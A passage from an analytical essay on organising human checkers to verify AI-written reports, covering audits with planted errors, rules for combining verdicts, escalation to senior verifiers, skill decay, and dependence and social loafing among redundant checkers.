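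A trainee can meet that pass mark without checking anything. Suppose the auditor counts how many of 100 filled prescriptions are right after the trainee has checked them, and the fillers make errors in 1.5% of prescriptions. A trainee who checks nothing still passes 56% of the time, because the 100 prescriptions often contain no more than one error. At an error rate of 3.6%, the same trainee passes 12% of the time. The audit therefore becomes easier to pass as the fillers get better, even if the trainee checks no better.

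Planting known errors in the test solves this problem. Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet (1995), in *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program*, describe a test at a hospital in British Columbia. Technicians checked medicines for six wards, with three or four errors planted in each ward's medicines. To pass, they needed 99.8% accuracy, which the hospital equated to two errors per 1,200 strips of medicine. All seven candidates passed.

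If the test contained about 1,200 strips, a candidate could miss two of the 18 to 24 planted errors and still score 99.8%. With 12,000 strips, a candidate could miss all of them and get the same score. The pass mark should therefore be the share of planted errors a person catches, with a separate limit on false alarms.

The test also needs enough planted errors. If it has 20 and allows two misses, a checker who misses a fifth of errors passes about 21% of the time, and one who misses only 5% fails about 8% of the time. An organisation that trains 20 checkers at once will probably certify a few weak ones unless it uses a longer test or retests them.

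Most of the pharmacy schemes do retest their checkers, on very different schedules. The dialysis programme audited its technicians every month and required 99.75% accuracy. Paluck and colleagues describe quarterly audits. The North Dakota scheme audits each checker twice in the first year and once a year after that. Anyone who fails must repeat the audit within a month, and anyone who fails again must repeat the training. Iowa's rules (Iowa Legislature, 2019) set the audit sample at 1% of the prescriptions each technician verifies or 25 prescriptions, whichever is greater.

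An organisation can't rely on complaints instead. Paluck and colleagues also compared pharmacists and technicians in daily work, using errors that nurses reported to the pharmacy. Over seven months, nurses reported 33 errors in 208,592 strips, with no significant difference between the groups. But nurses don't notice or report every error. Readers of a long safety report would report even fewer, since most never look at the underlying data.

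Checkers may not need to understand much about the work. James, Davies and Kinchin (2010), in *Understanding vs. competency*, found that both students and staff pharmacists could spot dispensing errors with only a superficial understanding of how dispensing works, but could not identify the weaknesses in the system that lead to errors. An organisation can therefore keep the course short if it wants checkers only to catch errors, but it will need somebody else to work out why the AI system keeps making them.

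The last part of the training covers what the checker may decide. The North Dakota rules list seven things to confirm for each prescription: the patient, dose, strength, drug, form, storage and quantity. A checker who finds a mistake records it and discusses it with the person who filled the prescription. For an AI-written report, a sensible rule would let the checker pass or fail the assigned item and write down any other doubt, but not decide that a failed item doesn't matter. Someone who has read the report's conclusion would judge whether an error, such as a wrong percentage, changes it.

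Training and auditing checkers also takes attention. Klammer and Ensom estimated that checking took 3,468 hours a year, whether pharmacists or technicians did it. Their cost figures imply that using technicians added about 135 person-hours a year for training and 260 pharmacist-hours for audits, or about 11% more attention. It still saved C$21,421 a year, or 18%, because technicians earned less. Klammer and Ensom assumed that technicians work as fast as pharmacists but timed neither group, so the study doesn't show which arrangement finds more errors per minute.

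### What companies do now

*Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020) describes three approvals for each proposed code change at Google. Another engineer confirms that the change is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the code agrees that it belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language approves its style and use of the language. One person can give all three approvals if they are qualified to.

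Engineers at Google get certified in a programming language by sending real changes to certified reviewers until those reviewers are satisfied, which is a little like the pharmacy audits. But everyone involved is a professional programmer, so Google has split the authority to approve a change only among people who could have written one.

Companies that train AI systems have recently moved away from general checkers. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had laid off about 500 general annotators, people who label data and rate the model's answers. The company said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, seeking people with knowledge of fields such as science, medicine and finance.

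The xAI layoffs count against the narrow-role view to some extent, since the company had reason to prefer cheaper labour if it was good enough. But a narrow checker, who answers one well-defined question, has a different job from a generalist, who rates whole answers in every subject. A company may need a doctor to judge whether a diagnosis is sound and still use someone else to confirm that the answer quotes the patient's test results correctly. The layoffs are evidence of what xAI was short of, but they don't measure how accurately anyone worked.

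### Where future seniors come from

Pharmacy can divide its work this way without running out of pharmacists because pharmacists train at university instead of starting as technicians. No comparable school teaches people to verify AI output. If people learn to judge whole reports by working through them, a junior who spends five years matching percentages to tables will get very good at that task but won't learn to judge a whole report. Murray reports on the work of economists who have a similar worry about AI taking over entry-level jobs.

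*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how an organisation loses this kind of skill. Its staff work alongside an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Their skill fades without practice and comes back through practice and training, and the organisation chooses how much of these to pay for. In the main illustration, it bears the full cost of every error it misses, so it has no reason to be careless.

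An organization may still let the skill lapse. Gan and Gan measure skill as d′², from signal detection theory, and add the person's value to the automated checker's. By their formula, with false alarms held at 5%, raising human skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from 53% to 87% when the person works with their weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with their strongest. The training costs the same in either case, so it is a worse investment when the checker is better, as long as the checker keeps working.

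| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from assumed values. Over a long history that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest, so relying on a strong checker is reasonable. The risk is that a breakdown will coincide with something important.

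A good team of narrow human checkers could have the same effect, though Gan and Gan do not model one. When the team handles nearly everything on the list, an extra hour spent training a future senior adds little to this month's results. A "breakdown" would then be a new kind of report for which the list is wrong. One weakness in the analogy is that narrow checkers might free seniors to spend all their time on hard cases, which could keep them in better practice. Gan and Gan allow that some tools make expertise more valuable, but this helps an organisation's existing seniors, not its juniors.

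Evidence that real people lose skill this way is only suggestive. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before an AI aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may have contributed to the drop. The study also doesn't cover junior narrow checkers, who never acquire the skill those doctors already had.

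Starting to train when the shortage appears is too late. If a share q of the skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to have any effect, an organisation that needs skill K throughout must begin with

K / q^(L−1).

For now, this section measures skill by the number of senior verifiers. An organisation that always needs ten seniors, loses 10% of them a year and takes five years to train a new one must start with 10 / 0.9⁴, or about 15, if nobody is already in training. It needs fewer if some people are already partway through.

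Some jobs legally require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. They suggest similar rules for people who check AI output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum.

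The equivalent for a junior would be to verify a whole report alone every so often, then go through it with a senior who has read the same one. Suppose an organisation verifies 120 reports a year at ten hours each, or 1,200 hours. Having all 20 narrow checkers do one ten-hour reading every quarter would add 800 hours, which few organisations would pay for. Having only the four most promising do it would add 160 hours, or 13%, plus the senior's time for the discussions. Those readings might also turn up errors that the list didn't cover.

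## Combining verdicts and deciding what goes to the senior

When the trained checkers finish, the organisation must turn their twenty verdicts into one. It can combine them by a fixed rule, pass some of them to the senior verifier, or do both. These choices change how many errors get through, even if each checker performs the same.

### Four rules

- **Reject on any failure.** The work passes only if everyone passes it.
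- **Accept on any pass.** One approval is enough.
- **Majority.** The work passes if more than half of the checkers pass it.
- **Weighting by skill.** Verdicts from people who are right more often count for more.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of fallible decision makers affects an organisation's errors. In the 1985 version, they compare a hierarchy, where a project needs the approval of two bureaus in turn, with a polyarchy, where either of two firms can accept it. If each evaluator accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The second probability is larger unless p is 0 or 1, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

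Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to n people who accept a project if at least k of them approve. The chance of acceptance is

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Suppose five people check the same claim independently, and each passes a sound claim 90% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time.

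| Passes needed out of five | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept on any pass) | 83.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 (reject on any failure) | 0.2% | 41.0% |

The five people are the same in every row. Which row is best depends on how common faulty claims are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one claim in ten is faulty, a majority is the best rule when accepting a faulty claim is up to about 5 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Requiring four passes is best between 5 and 104 times, and requiring all five is best above that. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a majority is best when each person is equally likely to make either kind of mistake and a randomly chosen project is worth nothing on average, but few organisations that check AI output will meet both conditions exactly.

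A hierarchy can also use less attention than a committee, because it can stop at the first rejection, while a committee has all five people evaluate everything. With the numbers above, five checkers working in turn would spend an average of 1.4 evaluations on a faulty claim and 4.1 on a sound one. Stopping early makes sense if the organisation will throw away whatever fails, but if it wants a list of all 12 errors in a safety report, the other checkers need to continue.

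### When the checkers have different questions

The formula assumes that everyone answers the same question. If twenty checkers each answer a different question, a majority vote makes no sense. One may find that the incident table contradicts the session log while the other nineteen pass their own items. A majority vote would accept the report by 19 to 1, although none of the nineteen looked at the table.

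When checkers answer different questions, then, any single failure has to count. This leads to the false alarms described earlier. If 20 checkers each wrongly fail sound work 2% of the time, rejecting on any failure rejects 33% of sound reports. Requiring two failures would reduce this to 6%, but would also pass a report in which only one checker correctly identified a serious error. Rejecting on any failure would keep false rejections to 5% only if each checker's false-alarm rate were below 0.26%.

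The problem is worse if the 2% applies to each item and every checker has eight items. A sound report must then pass 160 checks, and 96% of sound reports would fail at least one. In a long report, a failed item should therefore get a second look before anyone rejects anything.

Giving each item to three people and taking a majority vote wastes much of their work at equal attention. Suppose one person with the full time for an item catches an error 80% of the time. Under the detection formula, three people with a third of the time each catch it 42% of the time, and at least two of them catch it only 37% of the time. If one person's objection is enough, the three together catch it 80% of the time. When an error is obvious once somebody points it out, two people who missed it shouldn't be able to outvote the one who saw it.

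Voting is better suited to questions where people reach different conclusions from the same evidence, such as whether a source supports a sentence. Even there, the result can depend heavily on the exact rule for combining verdicts, as it did when Ought combined its judges' estimates about film reviews.

### One good judge against fifteen weaker ones

If checkers make independent mistakes and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 15 is right 95.0% of the time, which matches one expert with that accuracy. If each is right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 checkers to reach the same accuracy.

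Replacing one senior with 15 checkers may take less extra attention than the ratio suggests, because each checker may need only a short time to reach 70% accuracy. Suppose a senior is right 95% of the time, and 15 equally skilled people each spend a fifteenth of the senior's time on the same task. If evidence builds up evenly with time, as in the signal-detection calculation earlier, each would be right about 66% of the time and their majority about 91%. The majority falls four percentage points short of the senior because each person reports only pass or fail. These figures leave out the time each person needs to read in, and they assume that the 15 make unrelated mistakes, which people with the same training seldom do.

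Sah and Stiglitz make a similar point about the budget view. They say that two people who can each process a given amount of information a month are not equivalent to one person who can process twice as much, because communication is costly and imperfect.

### Weighting by skill

An organisation that knows how often each person is right can do better than count heads. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked on this problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They proved that the best rule is always a weighted majority, according to *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, and that someone who is right with probability p should have the weight

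w = log(p / (1 − p)).

Berend and Sapir's *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* gives an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand. The odds of being right are multiplied together for everyone on the same side, and the side with the larger product prevails. A senior who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19. Three checkers who are each right 70% of the time have combined odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7, so the senior should prevail even if all three disagree with the senior. Four such checkers have combined odds of 29.6 and should prevail over the senior.

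| Each checker is right | Weight (natural log) | Unanimous checkers a 95% senior should overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Any number |
| 55% | 0.20 | Up to 14 |
| 60% | 0.41 | Up to 7 |
| 70% | 0.85 | Up to 3 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 1 |

When the senior's weight exceeds everybody else's combined, the other votes cannot change the result, so the senior should decide alone and save the checkers' time on that question. But with 15 checkers who are right 70% of the time, the senior should give way if, and only if, at least ten of them disagree.

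Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, state that these weights apply when people judge independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The second condition rarely holds in checking, where most sentences are sound. Nitzan and Paroush, in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, also account for the decision maker's preferences and biases, and work out when the best rule is a simple majority, the expert alone, or a rule in between.

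A single accuracy figure also hides the difference between a pass and a fail. Take a checker who catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of sound items. A fail from this checker multiplies the odds of an error by 40, while a pass divides them by only about 5. If 5% of items are faulty, an item that this checker fails has a 68% chance of containing an error. If a second, equally good checker then passes the item, the chance is still 30%, so the organisation should not let the two verdicts cancel out.

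Rank is a poor guide to the weights. In the pharmacy studies, trained technicians were about as good as pharmacists at matching a medicine to its order, so when the two disagreed about a label, there was no reason to assume the pharmacist was right. An organisation should estimate the weights separately for each kind of check, which will take a lot of data. A checker who gets 38 of 40 test items right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 84% and 99%, which would put the weight between 1.6 and 4.3. With so little data, giving the checkers equal weights is probably safer than relying on an imprecise estimate for each one.

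### Crowds measured against experts

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Jennifer Allen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether many untrained people can replace a few professional fact-checkers, using 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professionals researched each article, and 1,128 Americans recruited online rated articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople agreed with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals agreed with one another.

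*Moderating with the Mob*, published the same year by William Godel and colleagues, came to a less hopeful conclusion. Laypeople and professionals made 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Godel and colleagues tried simple voting rules and machine-learning models trained on the crowd's answers. The models did better than the voting rules, but neither identified false news as well as the professionals did. Both methods did best when they used only people with high political knowledge.

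The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Allen and colleagues asked whether the crowd's ratings tracked those of professionals. The professionals often disagreed with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a fairly easy standard to meet. Godel and colleagues asked whether the crowd could identify false stories as well as a professional could. Their stories were also very new, so there may have been little published material to check them against. Godel and colleagues' question is closer to the one an organisation faces when deciding which reports to release.

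Neither study tested trained narrow checkers, and checkers can't spot a wrong percentage on page 140 by its implausibility, as they can with a false headline. I would therefore not infer much from either study about the 12 errors in the invented report.

Cochrane Crowd is closer to the narrow-role view. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives volunteers on this platform a short training module, then asks them to read the title and summary of a study and say whether it describes a randomised trial. Under the basic agreement rule, a record leaves the queue once three people in a row have given it the same label. If they disagree, or somebody is unsure, the record goes to an experienced resolver.

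In 2021, Anna Noel-Storr and colleagues compared the platform with conventional screening by two people. On the main task, the crowd correctly identified 99.1% of the trials and 99.0% of the other records. Across three related tasks, between 16.6% and 19.7% of records needed an expert. Volunteers with brief training and one clear question can therefore handle about four-fifths of the records almost without error, but at least three people have to read every record.

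The volunteers also seem to make some of the same mistakes. If each had a 94% chance of being right on every record, independently of the others, three volunteers would disagree on about 17% of records, which is close to the observed rate. But all three would wrongly dismiss only about 1 in 4,600 trials, whereas the crowd missed nearly 1 in 100. The resolvers may have caused some of those misses, but a few badly written summaries probably misled almost everyone who read them.

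Experts sometimes work under an agreement rule too. According to *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020), three domain experts checked each of the 1,539 statistical claims in the 2018 edition of the International Energy Agency's yearly report, which took months. Karagiannis and colleagues built a system that breaks each claim into smaller questions, such as which table and row to look at, and suggests answers. A claim leaves the queue when the checkers' answers are unanimous. In a user study with the agency's own fact-checkers, the system halved checking time. These checkers knew the energy data well, so the result is more relevant to asking smaller questions than to using less experienced staff.

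### What should go up

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives the standard account of escalation. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who can solve rarer ones. The specialists spend no time on routine problems, and the workers don't have to learn things they would seldom use. But every problem passed up takes some of a specialist's time, even if the specialist can't solve it either.

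Suppose 16 checkers have ten items each and refer 5% of the 160 to the senior. At five minutes each, those eight referrals take the senior 40 minutes. If nervous checkers refer 15%, the senior needs two hours. The organisation can reduce the load by training the checkers better or by writing clearer questions, since many referrals will come from people who don't know what counts as a pass.

An escalation procedure for the safety report could look like this:

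1. Each checker answers "pass", "fail" or "can't tell" and writes down the evidence in one line, such as "text says 41, table says 14".
2. A second checker looks at every failure that a simple comparison can settle. If both see the mistake, it goes straight to whoever has to correct the report.
3. The senior gets the items where the two disagree, the "can't tell" items, and any confirmed error that could change the report's conclusion.
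4. The senior sees the question and the evidence first, and writes down an answer before seeing the checkers' verdicts, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did before they saw the AI agent's.
5. Somebody adds a few passed items to the senior's queue without marking them as passed.

The second step saves the senior time. If the senior needs half an hour to settle a false alarm in a long report, and checkers wrongly fail 2% of 160 sound items, the false alarms alone would take 96 minutes. A second checker who recognises three-quarters of them as false would reduce this to 24 minutes.

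### A mixed arrangement

The organisation can also reserve some of the senior's time for the errors that narrow checkers can't see. In the invented case, 16 checkers could spend 30 minutes each, or 480 minutes in total, leaving 120 for the senior. The checkers would look for the nine local errors and the senior only for the three cross-part ones. Each person would need six minutes to get familiar with the material.

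The checkers have 384 minutes left. At the rate used earlier, 0.005 per minute, they find 1 − exp(−1.92), or 85.3%, of the local errors, which is 7.7 of the nine. If the senior looks only for cross-part errors and finds them at a rate of 0.015 per minute, the senior finds 81.9% of them in 114 minutes, or about 2.5 of the three. Together, the checkers and the senior find 10.1 of the 12 errors.

| Arrangement (600 minutes) | Local errors found | Cross-part errors found | Total |
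|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checkers, no senior | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Senior alone, 0.005 for all errors | 8.5 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| 16 checkers and senior | 7.7 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Same, but senior also settles eight referrals | 7.7 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Same as third row, but senior's rate is 0.005 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Same as third row, but checkers lose 120 minutes to other overheads | 6.6 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

The mixed arrangement finds about 1.2 fewer errors than the senior alone but uses only a fifth of the senior's time. In ten hours, one senior could help verify five reports. Those reports would also take 40 hours of checkers' time, so the higher output doesn't show that splitting finds more errors per minute. The mixed arrangement works well for an organisation that has plenty of checkers and few seniors.

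Under these assumptions, the best amount of time to give the senior is about 130 minutes, though 120 minutes produces almost the same total. An organisation that considers cross-part errors more serious should give the senior more time.

The rate of 0.015 is the weakest assumption. It is three times the ordinary rate, and reading the whole report carefully takes 300 minutes, so the senior would have to go straight to the definitions, methods and conclusions and skip most of the rest. Each checker could help by listing the definitions and totals that their part uses. With sixteen short lists on one page, the senior might see at once that chapters 2 and 9 define a serious incident differently.

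If each checker spends three minutes on such a list, the checkers together find about 0.4 fewer local errors. The lists are worth the time if they raise the senior's rate from 0.015 to about 0.024. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do, but an organisation could test it by planting a few cross-part errors.

### Errors that nobody flags

In Garicano's account, workers know when they can't solve a problem, but a checker who overlooks an error doesn't know they have missed anything. The checker approves the item without sending it to the senior, so even a very skilled senior can't catch the error.

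If the checkers catch 70% of the errors and the senior correctly confirms 95% of those, the organisation catches 66.5%. A senior who never made a mistake would raise this only to 70%. In the mixed arrangement, about 1.3 local errors get past the checkers, and a busy escalation queue doesn't reveal them. Few referrals could mean either that the checkers are careless or that the reports are excellent.

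The usual remedy is for the senior to check a random sample of the items that passed. This catches few of the remaining errors. If 1.3 errors remain among 160 passed items, a sample of two has less than a 2% chance of including one. The sample is mainly useful for measuring how much the checkers miss. Checking two items, at three minutes each, takes the senior six minutes per report, and after 150 reports the organisation has results for 300 items. If all 300 were sound, the true error rate among passed items is probably below 1%.

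This assumes that the senior notices every error in the sample. If the senior catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 1.25%.

When the senior finds an error, the organisation should look for others with the same cause. For example, if a checker accepted a citation because the source's title sounded right, somebody should recheck that checker's other citations. The sample can also include whole pages that the senior reads with no particular question in mind, because this can reveal a question missing from the list. Rechecking a passed item only tests whether the checker answered the question correctly.

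### Filtering before the expert

Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, which automates this division of labour for AI-written solutions to mathematical problems. One part of the system proposes possible errors and another judges them. Only solutions that pass this check go to a human expert.

The system splits a solution into two parts and can split each part again. A language model looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full text always available. The judging model then assesses each proposed error 16 times, voting each time on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. If the share of votes against the solution reaches a threshold for any one error, the system rejects the solution. Voting on each proposed error and rejecting the whole if any one is confirmed is also a sensible rule for human checkers.

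Nie and colleagues compared this with asking the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole solution and rejecting the solution if enough verdicts were negative. They set the thresholds so that each method wrongly rejected at most 5% of the valid solutions.

| Invalid solutions filtered out | Voting on the whole | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
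| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average across three sets of problems and their strictness settings, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained judge. Adding more votes on the whole solution eventually stopped helping, because a model that keeps overlooking a mistake will also overlook it in later votes. Moving the threshold reduces either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections but increases the other.

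At a 5% limit on lost solutions, OSVerify also did better than voting at every computing budget tested on the research-level problems. Separate roles therefore beat repeated readings of the whole solution at equal effort. They would do less well with people, because the model rereads the full solution for every question, which would take more time than human checkers have.

If one research-level solution in ten is valid, an expert without a filter reads ten solutions for each valid one. Voting reduces this to about 7.1 and OSVerify to about 5.0. The gains would probably be somewhat smaller in real use, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same problems they used to measure performance.

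They also ran the system, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held up after revision.

The expert never sees the valid solutions that this kind of filter rejects, which is the reverse of the escalation problem. An organisation that uses one should therefore sample the rejected work as well as the accepted work.

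### Senior approval of AI-assisted code

Software companies also have to decide which changes a senior engineer should see. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail website, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both this report and Amazon's denial that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code.

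The reported rule is disputed and unconfirmed, but as described it would select changes for senior review by who made them and with what tool. As more code comes from AI, nearly every change by a junior engineer would qualify, and the seniors would face the same overload as the reviewers that He and colleagues studied. A senior with two hours a day can spend 15 minutes on each of eight changes, but only three minutes on each of forty.

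The rule might also have missed the one incident that Amazon connects to AI. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior who reviewed the change without knowing where the advice came from might have had no reason to doubt it.

Selecting changes by the damage they could do looks more promising. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note, first reported by CNBC, in which a senior vice president said that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the retail site. That would reserve senior attention for changes where a mistake could do serious damage, whether or not AI was involved.

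Other published rules require a second person but not a senior one. After an earlier incident at its cloud business, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)* reports that an AI agent at Docusign reviews code against the company's rules, such as how a program may access a database, while human reviewers remain accountable for whatever goes into production. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, according to IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*. Human reviewers there increasingly see code that an AI reviewer has already approved, so they need to know how often its approval is wrong.

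## Keeping checkers independent and attentive

A checker may read a piece of work less carefully if they know that a colleague has already approved it or will look at it later. Two checkers who took the same course may overlook the same errors. In both cases, the checkers provide less protection than their number suggests. Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety have a formula for estimating the shortfall.

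### What a second checker adds

In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often plant staff make mistakes. They call independence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work. If their misses were independent, two people who each miss 10% of errors would both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of them.

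They sort dependence into five levels, from zero to complete. Let p be the second checker's ordinary chance of missing an error. If the first checker has missed it, the second checker's chance of missing it rises to

(1 + αp) / (1 + α),

where α is 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate and 1 for high. *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system* gives the formula in this general form. With p at 10%, it produces these results:

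| Dependence | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss | Independent checkers the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 1.3 |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |

At moderate dependence, the second checker behaves as if automatically repeating the first one's miss one time in seven and working independently the rest of the time. At high dependence, the automatic repeat happens half the time. Better checkers therefore don't remove the problem. If each misses only 1% of errors, two independent checkers both miss 1 error in 10,000, while two moderately dependent ones both miss about 15 in 10,000.

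The levels are rough, so Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to use real data wherever they exist and to pick the higher level when in doubt. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise the levels for spanning the range inconsistently, and the table does jump from 55% to 100%.

The pair in the table also uses twice as much attention as one checker. If one person misses 10% of errors in half an hour, the detection formula predicts that they will miss 1% in a full hour. Two people with half an hour each match this only if their misses are independent, and at moderate dependence they miss more than 2%. But the formula also treats one person's two half-hours as independent, which is doubtful. Swain and Guttmann's chapter is mostly about dependence between tasks that one person does. At equal attention, a second person helps if they repeat the first person's misses less often than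 the first person would on another reading.

In the invented case, suppose the organisation divides the safety report into ten parts and gives each part to two people. Each person has 24 minutes left after reading in and, at the rate used earlier, misses 30.1% of the local errors in that part. If the two people's misses are independent, the pairs find 90.9% of the local errors, the same share as 20 people who each check a twentieth of the report alone. At moderate dependence the pairs find 87.9%, and at high dependence 80.4%.

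Pairs do better than single checkers if the two checkers don't share blind spots. With the 10% chance of a blind spot used earlier, pairs find 86.2% of the local errors, compared with 81.8% for single checkers.

### Why people miss the same errors

Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities. Twenty narrow checkers who took the same four-hour course have nearly the same training. To reduce dependence between two people checking the same item, an organisation could choose them from different backgrounds or have a different person write each one's instructions.

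Another cause is misleading evidence. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence between larger tasks comes from a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. They distinguish this from a slip. If one checker misreads 41 as 14, the next is no more likely to do so. But if a table's heading says "all serious incidents" and the table leaves out those that didn't put anyone in hospital, a second checker will probably misunderstand it in the same way. According to Whaley and Kelly, new information that makes somebody reconsider breaks the dependence, but a different person or a long gap between the checks doesn't guarantee independence.

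Their example is a real event at a nuclear plant that was shut down at the time. A valve opened by accident, and the reactor's cooling system lost about 2,000 gallons of water. The operators stopped the leak within 17 minutes, but the safety analysis had to consider what would have happened if they had failed to notice it. Whaley and Kelly argue that this failure would not have made the next one more likely, because the falling water level would have disturbed the pumps and set off alarms, giving the operators new signs that something was wrong.

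For a report, this suggests giving the second checker different evidence. If one person compares the incident count in the text with the table, another can count the incidents in the session log. The second count doesn't depend on the table, so it can expose an error there that the first person could miss. Having both people compare the text with the table would take less effort but mainly protect against slips.

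Methods based on THERP usually assume that each extra checker adds less than the one before. SPAR-H, a simpler method that uses the same five levels of dependence, sets dependence to at least moderate for a second checker and at least high for a third. At those minimum levels, if each checker alone misses 10% of errors, two together miss 2.3% and three miss 1.3%, whereas three independent checkers would miss 0.1%. Whaley and Kelly restrict this rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they know and trust each other. It would therefore not apply to people who check a report separately without seeing each other's verdicts.

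### Expecting somebody else to catch the error

People also reduce their effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people, nearly all of them students, at a simulated control desk for a chemical plant. As one of three simultaneous jobs, each participant checked 144 decisions by an automated system against the raw data over about 48 minutes. Half the participants did this alone. The others believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same decisions, and that only the pair's joint result counted.

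Participants who worked alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and those with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125 different decisions on average, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. The pairs averaged about 169 full checks, of which 44 were repeats. Over the session, the number of checks fell slightly among people with a partner and rose slightly among those working alone. The automated system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the experiment measured how much people checked rather than how many errors they caught.

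*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments that included failures. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. But when participants with a partner expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than one person did. Anyone who assigns two people to the same items should therefore measure each person's performance separately and tell them so beforehand.

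Large groups might even do worse than one person. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which every extra person makes each member of a crew about 15% less reliable. Two or three people do better than one, but larger crews eventually do worse. In a similar example, if one person alone catches 90% of errors and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch 93.8%, three catch 93.6%, four catch 90.8% and five catch 83.2%. Nobody has measured how quickly effort falls in groups of 20 report checkers, but the assumption that it doesn't fall at all is hard to defend.

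The risk of loafing favours partition over replication. People loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other, and the only checker assigned to a question can't count on anyone else to answer it. But if the checkers believe that the senior verifier will read the whole report anyway, they still have the same reason to loaf as the people at the control desks.

### Does hiding the first verdict help?

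Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, studied people who check the same material one after the other. Participants looked for the letter E among Fs in 320 blurred images made to resemble mammograms. Only 32 images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and the others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

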